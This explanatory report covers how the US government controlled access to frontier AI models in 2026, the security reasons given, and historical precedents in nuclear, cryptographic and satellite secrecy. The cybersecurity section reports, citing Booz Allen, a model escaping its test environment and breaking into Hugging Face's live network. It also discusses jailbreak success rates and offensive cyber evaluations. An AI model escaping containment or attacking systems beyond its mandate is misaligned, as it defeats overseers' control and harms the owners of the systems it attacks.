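# Government control of access to frontier AI on national-security grounds, and whether undisclosed arrangements with AI companies exist

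## What does it mean for a government to control access to an AI model?

A government controls access to an AI model when it decides who may use the model, in what form and from what date, or when the developer makes these decisions but defers to the government's wishes. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make most of them. Until 2026 these companies largely chose their own customers and launch dates. In June 2026 the US government changed those choices twice, once with a legal order to Anthropic and once with a request to OpenAI. In August it settled the terms of a voluntary review of new models but did not publish those terms.

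If officials can influence a release under terms that outsiders cannot read, they and the companies may also have made agreements that outsiders do not know exist.

### How people reach a frontier model

A trained model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the software that runs it. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Most users of frontier models never have the weights and instead use hosted models, which run on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company. They reach these models through a website, an app, or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers.

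A developer can also host a model for a short list of customers. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI put its GPT-5.4-Cyber model behind a tiered programme in which government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Both companies were already talking with government agencies about who should get access, but they had set up their vetted lists before any official asked for one.

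The remaining route is to download the weights. CDT (2024), a Washington digital-rights group, named Llama-2, Falcon and Mistral among the models whose weights had been published by their developers, and contrasted these with systems available only over the web or an API. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide openness into compute, data, source code, weights and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The weights matter most for controlling access, because anyone who has them needs no permission to run the model.

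A developer can withdraw a hosted model in minutes because every answer depends on a server accepting a request. By changing what its servers accept, the developer can refuse one account, one country or everybody. Anthropic received the US government's letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), dated the same day, announced that the company was disabling two models for all customers. According to the statement, one of them had reached hundreds of millions of people.

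A government cannot switch off an open-weight model in the same way, because the copies run on other people's machines without contacting the developer. It can forbid further distribution and punish use, but it cannot recall the copies. The same is true of a copy stolen from a company's servers. Government control over an open-weight model is therefore effective mainly before publication.

### Six forms of control

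The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that a proper debate about access has to cover who gets it, how and when. Governments can intervene on each of these with more or less force. The forms of control below are ordered from weakest to strongest, based on how much of the decision moves from the company to the state.

1. The government tests a model before release, with the developer's consent. A US testing body announced agreements of this kind with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
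2. The government asks the developer to hold a release back. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first such request before a launch according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).
3. The government approves a list of users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials were approving access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer", with 20 partners at the start, as Quartz (2026) reported.
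4. The government bars some users. The June letter required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
5. The government orders the developer to supply it. The nearest illustration is a bill and not a law: under the American AI Security Act, which MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release.
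6. The state owns the model or its developer. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, built the Falcon models and then let anyone download them.

The Falcon case shows that owning a model lets a state decide who gets access, but does not determine whether it will restrict access. The order of the list also does not reflect how many people lose access. Neither side has claimed that the request to OpenAI was legally binding, yet it turned a planned open launch into a preview for at most a couple of dozen organisations. The order to Anthropic covered only foreign nationals, but everyone lost access to the models, including Americans, because Anthropic concluded that it could not comply more narrowly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, therefore advises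 AI companies to consider whether they need controls that establish their users' nationality. A company that already had such controls could have followed the same order with much less disruption to its customers.

A single case can also fit two levels of government control. OpenAI's case began as a request to delay and, as Altman described it, became approval of a list. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports the company's milder public account, which was that it shared names and the government gave feedback. Whether that feedback amounts to approval depends on what happens when the government says no, and neither account explains that.

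### The offices involved

Four bodies recur in what follows, and their powers differ a good deal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, the laws that require permission to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. It has the strongest power of the four because it can require a licence, and a company that ignores the requirement breaks the law. US law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export (a "deemed export"), so an export rule could apply to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed the June letter himself, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

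The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is a White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy and handles the review of frontier models. It was one of the two offices that approached OpenAI. It relies mostly on persuasion and its closeness to the president. Sean Cairncross led it until November 2026, when the White House replaced him with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

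The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, measures what models can do. Developers often give it versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that its evaluators see the full capability, and its agreements allow for testing in classified settings. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. It has no power of its own to stop a launch. It is also small and unsettled. In November Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year and reported that it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. (The centre now has a longer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and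 Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The older name is kept here.)

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government and has about eight times the budget, according to the same report. It tests models that developers choose to show it, and it is not a regulator. A clean result from a testing body does not bind the rest of government. Anthropic says UK AISI was one of the bodies that spent weeks trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the US government still issued its order three days after the launch.

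The NSA belongs beside these four because its director decides which models are capable enough to fall under the voluntary review. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up that review and gave the director this role. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing from another law firm, Ropes & Gray, points out that this puts the decision with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator. That matters for disclosure because the threshold is classified.

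### What counts as an undisclosed arrangement

An undisclosed arrangement is an understanding between a government and a developer about a model's release or who may use it, where the understanding or its terms are not public. Examples would include a private promise to delay a model's release by a month, or a secret list of companies barred from using it. A ministry's ordinary contract for chatbot subscriptions would not count, even if the price were confidential, because it doesn't affect anyone else's access.

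Arrangements come in three grades of openness, and only the last two are undisclosed.

*Published* means that the terms are public. The White House accord with six technology companies comes close to this. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, after a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House listed the signatories' promises and deadlines, including an external auditor by the end of the year. The accord concerns the companies' internal controls and not their customers, so it is a better example of published terms than of access control.

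*Withheld* means that the public knows an arrangement exists but cannot read its terms. The clearest example is the framework, which sets out how voluntary review works. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to release it and that only selected companies would know the details. That month, several senators also wrote to the administration to ask what public process and standards it used to limit access to advanced models (U.S. Senate, 2026).

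*Concealed* means that the public does not know the arrangement exists. Nobody can point to a current example, because an arrangement that is publicly known belongs in another grade. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives hypothetical examples in which officials secretly demand changes to what a model will say as a condition of its release, or let only one political party use a new model before an election. The think tank presents these as things that secrecy would permit and does not claim that either has happened.

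The grades apply to individual terms as well as whole arrangements. Executive Order 14409 is public, including the provision that the government may see a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners (organisations cleared for early use) do. The threshold is classified, and the framework has been withheld. Companies may want some of the confidentiality themselves, because the order provides for nondisclosure and intellectual-property terms that protect them when they hand over an unreleased model.

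An arrangement can also change grade quickly. Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick on 24 June. On 25 June The Information, a technology news site, reported on Altman's memo to staff, and on 26 June OpenAI confirmed the government's request in its launch post. The public did not know about the request for some period before 25 June, though OpenAI may have always planned to disclose it at launch.

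### Agreement, request and order

When a company holds back a model after talking to officials, the same outward behaviour can have three different causes.

An order is legally binding, so the company must obey even if it disagrees, as Anthropic did in June while publicly disputing the government's reasons. In an agreement, each side promises something. For example, a developer promises early access and the government promises to protect the developer's secrets. A company can refuse a request, though its reasons for complying may include fear of the consequences of refusing.

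OpenAI placed itself in the last category. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it wrote that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. It did not want this process to become the long-term default, but was complying because this looked like the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. OpenAI's stated reason is self-interest, but the Center for American Progress attributes its compliance to fear. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's models offline two weeks earlier, and the think tank argues that OpenAI must have taken note, so the programme is "voluntary" in name only.

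The inference is reasonable, but it rests on the order of events, and other reporting complicates it. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went down. The wish to avoid harsher treatment also predates the June letter. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the leading developers as cooperating with the White House "to avoid more draconian steps". The letter probably strengthened an existing motive, though only OpenAI's executives could say by how much, and even they might not be sure.

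The distinction matters because the three causes leave different evidence. An order normally produces a dated, signed document that states its legal basis, and the company can challenge it in court. A complex agreement tends to leave drafts, emails and a final text on both sides, which a court or congressional committee could find. A request may be a single phone call. A company that guesses what officials want and acts before they ask may leave no record of contact, because there was none. Competition law has long had the same difficulty with rivals that raise their prices together, since each firm may have had its own reason and the parallel rise does not prove a deal.

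It also affects how to read a denial. In July two people told the broadcaster CNBC that the companies' partner lists would now need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. These statements could both be accurate, because the official was talking about releases and the sources were talking about lists of users. If officials only comment on names, and companies drop the ones officials seem unhappy with, the government has shaped the list without formally approving anything. An investigator would then find no agreement in any file, but would be wrong to conclude that the companies had chosen freely.

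## Why would national security lead a government to restrict access?

A government might restrict a frontier model to give software defenders time before attackers get the same tool, to keep people from using it to make biological or chemical weapons, to stop a rival state from copying or stealing it, or to keep a military or intelligence advantage. These reasons call for different restrictions. A government worried about criminal hackers should want software companies to have the model early, while one seeking an intelligence advantage might want nobody else to have it. Outsiders can therefore ask whether a visible restriction fits the reason officials give, even when the terms of the arrangement are secret.

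### Time to repair software

A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who maintain the software and the people who want to break into it. Maintainers are slower because they have to find a flaw, write a fix and get users to install it, while an attacker needs only one machine that still lacks the fix. If maintainers get the model first, they can remove many of the flaws before attackers start looking.

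One reason the US government has given is that it expects criminals and foreign adversaries to get these capabilities and wants to strengthen the country's systems first. ONCD, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this on 2 December 2026, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). In June, the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies had warned in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that the timeline was months, not years.

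Much of the public evidence for this worry comes from UK AISI, which lets models attack simulated company networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

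These networks were easy targets. They had no human defenders or defensive software, the models started with a foothold inside the network, and they were not penalised for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that a model can take over a small, poorly protected network once someone has given it access, which is a danger for many organisations but not for a well-defended bank.

UK AISI addressed part of this gap with Zero Energy, a simulation that has stronger protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards,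 no security team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. A deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

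OpenAI's own assessment of Astra went further. In August 2026 the company wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities* reports that by September OpenAI believed it had. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given a high-level goal. A developer that grades its own model has mixed motives, because a "Critical" rating brings costly safeguards but also advertises the model's power.

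An AI model has also carried out an attack outside a simulation. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US defence contractor Booz Allen, reports that in July 2026 a model escaped its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, using flaws it had found by itself.

The evidence supports giving defenders a head start, but restrictions can easily deny them access to the models too. Many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), because a request to test one's own network looks much like a request to attack someone else's. In August, OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version for defenders it had vetted. This helps organisations that have the staff to apply and the credentials to qualify, but does less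 for a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software that thousands of companies depend on.

The alternative to limiting a model to a restricted list of users is to release it publicly with safeguards, but users can sometimes bypass them. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still succeeded, and an attacker can try more than once. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, argues that no model has ever avoided being jailbroken. If so, a jailbreak like the one the government cited against Fable 5 could justify withholding almost any capable model, so officials would need to say how serious a jailbreak must be to justify restricting access.

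### When the repair takes years

The time argument is hard to apply to cryptography because replacing an encryption method takes far longer than fixing an ordinary software flaw. CNA (2026) reported that on 3 December 2026 the White House repeated its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The joint statement of 2 December included the same assessment but did not specify which cryptographic systems the discoveries affected.

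The best-documented possible reason is a result that Anthropic published on 30 November. Its unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm that attacks the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two encryption standards that the US government adopted in 2024 because it expected them to withstand quantum computers. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the algorithm beats known methods only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses, and is far slower at practical sizes. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that an independent panel of 21 researchers put the cost of breaking today's encryption this way at a number with at least 302 digits. Anthropic had shared the findings with the US government. In July it had also published improved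 attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, neither of which affected systems in use.

Anthropic's result does not fit the government's statement very well. The agencies referred to "some cryptography currently in use" and urged everyone to move faster to the new standards, but Anthropic's algorithm attacks two of those standards in theory. Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI's sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption* quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that he could not give all the details yet. Asked what was affected, he told people to assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, the older methods that the new standards are meant to replace. Researchers had said that Anthropic's work does not threaten RSA. Officials and companies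 were therefore probably discussing at least one other finding that they had not fully published, though Prince may just have been telling people to prepare for the worst.

Suppose a model could break one of these older methods. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a June memo, tells federal agencies to reduce as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 31 December 2030, about 54 months later. If the model were held back for 30 days, agencies working at a steady pace would finish about a fiftieth of the work in that time. Restricting access could protect the older systems only if it lasted for years and nobody else made the same discovery.

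### Biological and chemical weapons

The most serious argument for restricting access is that a model could help more people cause an epidemic. Nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading between people, whereas a company can fix its software after an attack. Even a small increase in the number of people able to cause an epidemic could therefore outweigh large benefits elsewhere. This argument supports lasting limits on what a model will help with. Delaying access by a month would do little, because people would be just as vulnerable to a new virus afterward.

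The argument depends on whether a model helps people do the physical work, which is harder than answering exam questions about it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either only the internet or the internet and the leading AI models of the time. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work individually on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group used models without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

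Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into capable virologists, but weaker evidence that they made no difference. Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a lower chance with AI) to 2.62.

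The trial also did not include trained biologists with laboratories and funding, who might worry a government most and may need help with different problems. Its tasks did not cover chemical weapons. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, but newer models may make these mistakes less often. A government that restricted a 2026 model on biological grounds would therefore need more recent evidence. That evidence could come from classified tests, but outsiders could not check them.

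A filter can block help with dangerous biology and leave the model available for everything else, so even strong evidence of that danger would not obviously justify cutting off whole groups of users. The case for restricting the entire model depends on how often people get past the filter.

### Copying and theft by rival states

A rival can copy a hosted model's abilities without having its weights. It sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese AI companies were doing this to American models on an industrial scale. A rival can also steal the weights, through hackers or an employee.

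Restricting who can use a model makes most sense as a defense against distillation, which requires access to the model. It also offers some protection against theft by insiders if the restriction covers employees, as the June letter to Anthropic did. A ban on foreign nationals is better suited to preventing copying than jailbreaks, because American criminals can use jailbreaks too. RUSI notes that the government's justification included both the jailbreak and a broader concern about technologies "essential to the national security of the United States".

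Nationality is a crude filter, though. A company that wants to copy a model can open accounts through an American intermediary, while millions of honest foreign customers lose access. Distillation takes a great many questions, so a developer could instead look for accounts that behave like copiers, whatever their nationality. Albergotti raises a larger objection. He argues that if the government applied the June rule to every laboratory, developing frontier models would become unprofitable and perhaps illegal, given how many foreigners work on them. The rule could then hurt the United States in its technology race with China.

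It is also unclear how much a rival gains from copying. CAISI (2026) and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never turned a flaw into full control of the program, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap, since a model trained by copying another might learn common skills but miss the rarest ones. The test scores alone cannot show how Moonshot trained its model.

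### Military and intelligence advantage

Spy agencies value software flaws that nobody else knows about, because these let them into an adversary's systems. A government that has the best model to itself for a while can stockpile such flaws and check its own networks for them. Booz Allen makes a version of this argument, saying that the United States must "create and sustain cyber overmatch", meaning a decisive lead in attack and defence. Booz Allen sells this kind of work to the government, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

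Using software flaws for spying conflicts with giving defenders time to fix them. A flaw is useful for spying only while it remains open, so an agency that wants to exploit it has a reason not to tell the company that could fix it. A 30-day government preview could serve either purpose, and its length alone doesn't show which. The conflict also matters for secrecy, because a government would be much more willing to announce that it was helping to repair software than to reveal which flaws it was keeping for its own use.

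The advantage may also be brief. According to Booz Allen, Chinese models already have meaningful offensive abilities, and suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous hacking tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August 2026.

### What does a 30-day delay buy?

The value of a delay depends on how soon attackers could get an equally capable model elsewhere. The most likely source is an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in May 2026 that these models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the gap was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

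For hacking, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from short tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which UK AISI regards as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A later Epoch AI analysis, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reaches a similar figure for GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the true lag could be longer.

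Suppose a developer finishes a closed model on day 0, and an open-weight model with the same hacking ability appears on day 120. Suppose also that the open-weight developers work independently, so holding back the closed model does not slow them down. The table shows the number of days on which private defenders can use the model but attackers cannot.

| Who gets the model | If safeguards hold after general release | If attackers get past them at once |
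|---|---|---|
| Everyone on day 0 | 120 days | 0 days |
| Government only for 30 days, then everyone | 90 days | 0 days |
| Government and selected defenders for 30 days, then everyone | 120 days | 30 days |

A month-long government-only preview, of the kind Executive Order 14409 allows, helps private defenders only if officials share what they find or use the month to strengthen the safeguards. Otherwise, if the safeguards hold, the preview uses up a quarter of the time defenders would have had. If trusted partners then got the model two weeks before everyone else, they would have that head start even if the safeguards were weak.

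The last row shows the useful kind of restriction. It doesn't delay the selected defenders if the safeguards hold, and it gives them a month if the safeguards fail. Other defenders still have to wait.

A seven-month lag would add 90 days to each figure in the middle column and nothing to the last column, because attackers who can get past the safeguards don't need to wait for an open-weight model. If open-weight developers need to train on the closed model's answers to catch up, a practice called distillation, a 30-day delay could hold them back by up to 30 days as well, and private defenders might lose no time to the government-only preview.

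A month's delay helps only if defenders can finish their repairs in that time. A browser maker that can write a fix in a week and install it automatically will gain a lot from 30 days. A hospital that updates its equipment once a year will probably be as exposed on day 31 as on day 1, so the delay would only postpone an attack.

Critics of restriction also say that foreign and open-weight models will fill the gap, and for attacks on weak networks this was already happening in July 2026. Kimi K3 came out 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An attacker with a poorly protected target may therefore not need a frontier model. The objection is weaker for difficult targets, since Kimi K3 failed to take full control through any of the 41 browser flaws. Withholding a frontier model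 thus mainly protects better-defended systems, and only until open-weight developers catch up.

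## How have governments controlled earlier strategic technologies?

Withholding a frontier model works only until someone else builds an equally good one. Governments faced the same problem with nuclear physics, cryptography, satellite images and influenza research. In all four cases, people outside the government held much of what it wanted to protect, so officials had to order, persuade or pay them to withhold it.

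### Nuclear physics

Early in 1939, physicists in New York and Paris found that a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits. If those neutrons split enough other nuclei, the reaction sustains itself and could drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted laboratories outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Under his plan, which Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret*, physicists would still send their papers to journals to prove who had been first, but the journals would hold them back while the manuscripts circulated among the cooperating laboratories.

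American and British physicists agreed to the secrecy pact, but it failed because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join. The group refused partly because a press release had made it look as though the Americans were already giving the secret away. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared losing credit and research money to anyone who broke it. They published in April 1939, and their results prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

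The second attempt to keep fission research secret succeeded because the war had changed people's minds. In April 1940 a US government committee on uranium declined to impose censorship, and an admiral at the meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired. Within weeks, without any officials taking part, his committee was blocking publication of every sensitive American paper.

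In a letter of 6 February 1940, Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to hold his paper on nuclear reactors because the government had shown "a certain amount of interest" and someone ought to check with Washington first (Szilard 1940). According to Weart, he persuaded a Princeton physicist that spring to hold back another paper by implying that there was an official effort to withhold papers. No such effort existed. A claim that the government wants something withheld is therefore weak evidence that the government has asked.

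The secrecy probably did some good. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a practical material for a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly kept the result quiet. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but they never obtained enough of it.

But withholding research could also alert other governments to it. Early in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed from American and British journals that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans had made the work secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) retells the episode. The existence of the censorship was public, since Time magazine reported that two national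 scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications.

After the war, Congress put the secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons and on producing the material for them, no matter who came up with it, until the government released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". According to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an earlier version of the bill included a section promising to release information "with the utmost liberality", but the version President Truman signed did not.

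The courts have never settled whether the rule can bind a private citizen who works out a secret independently. In March 1979 the government obtained an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer had drawn on unclassified sources, as Wikipedia's *Born secret* notes. That September a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. The magazine published the article in November. Its legal expenses came to about $250,000, according to the House Committee on Government Operations.

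The rule on restricted data remains in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced the 1946 act. The bomb has spread much more slowly than knowledge of how it works, mainly because it needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large industrial plant.

### Cryptography

The NSA had little competition from civilian codemakers in its first decades. In the 1970s, university researchers began publishing strong new encryption methods. The agency worried that foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break and that the published work might help them break American codes.

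One tool was the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which works through the patent system. Examiners check each patent application against the defence agencies' lists of sensitive subjects and show the agencies any application that matches. If the head of an agency decides that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. As the law stood in 1980, an inventor who then revealed the invention risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. An order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it. During a declared national emergency, however, orders remained in force without review, and the emergency that Truman declared in 1950 had this effect until March 1979.

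In fiscal 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 of them to government agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Most of the orders covered work that was already classified, but 43 covered applications with no classification markings. An inventor could appeal to the Commerce Secretary and claim compensation. The House Committee on Government Operations called the right to compensation "more illusory than real" and found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified.

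The inventor might not learn who had requested the order. David Pelton Moore, who had devised a rubber-based explosive, was under such an order from March 1956 to April 1957. The order ended his talks with a miners' union that was going to finance production. More than twenty years later, nobody had told him which agency had requested it.

Two secrecy orders issued in April 1978 were lifted within months because the inventors complained in public. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. The NSA asked for a secrecy order, newspapers reported it, and the Patent Office withdrew the order after eight weeks. Carl Nicolai and his co-inventors received an order on a cheap voice scrambler at about the same time, and that order lasted until October. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later said that a mid-level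 employee had been able to decide on Davida's device, and that the material was already in print. He said his own reviewers had disagreed about the scrambler, and he had chosen secrecy to be safe.

The NSA also seemed to try informal pressure. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote from his home address to warn an engineering society that its planned symposium on cryptography might break export law. A Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted alone, though his letter had looked like a threat from the agency. The same year, two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over cryptographic work. The foundation's staff had already looked into this and been told that no directive covered research.

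Inman then tried negotiation. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the result. A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel proposed that authors send their papers to the NSA when submitting them to a journal. The NSA could suggest changes, cuts or a delay, and an author who disagreed could go to a five-member panel. Participation and compliance were voluntary. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it resolved both objections with the authors.

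Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that a voluntary system could lead to a compulsory one. The NSA also had reservations, because a single breakthrough paper that its author chose not to submit could defeat the scheme. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article, judged that the system had failed. The system did prevent conflict for a while, but Wallerstein cautions that cryptography was unusually easy to police because it had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and one agency that understood all of those papers.

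Export controls lasted longer. US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so selling it abroad required a licence. In the 1990s American companies commonly sold foreign customers software with 40-bit keys and kept 128-bit keys for the home market. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student found the right one in about eight days by trying keys on his institute's computers when they were idle.

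By 1996, foreign companies were selling strong encryption, programmers were putting it on the internet for free, and online shops needed it. These changes, along with lawsuits such as *Bernstein v. United States*, pushed the government to move most commercial encryption off the munitions list that year and relax the remaining rules in January 2000. The public could always read these rules but could not find out which codes the NSA could break, so it had no way to judge whether the limits did more good than harm.

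### Satellite images

Satellite operators resemble AI developers more closely, because they are private companies that serve customers from equipment they control. A 1992 law requires American companies to have a licence to run an imaging satellite. A 1994 presidential directive let the Commerce Secretary limit what licensed companies could collect or sell, on national-security or foreign-policy grounds. The industry called this power "shutter control".

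The United States had never used its power to restrict commercial satellite imaging when it began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, and it did not do so then. Instead, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to all images of the war zone from Ikonos, a satellite owned by the company Space Imaging. The agency paid $1,912,500 a month, according to Aviation Week's *Shutter Control*. News organisations had been paying $500 a picture.

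Buying, unlike ordering, gave a struggling company the money to stay in business and avoided a lawsuit. Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism* says that a broadcasters' association had promised to challenge shutter control in court the first time the government used it. Rowberg's 2002 report for Congress, *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*, gives both reasons and adds that some critics thought the real aim was to control what the public saw.

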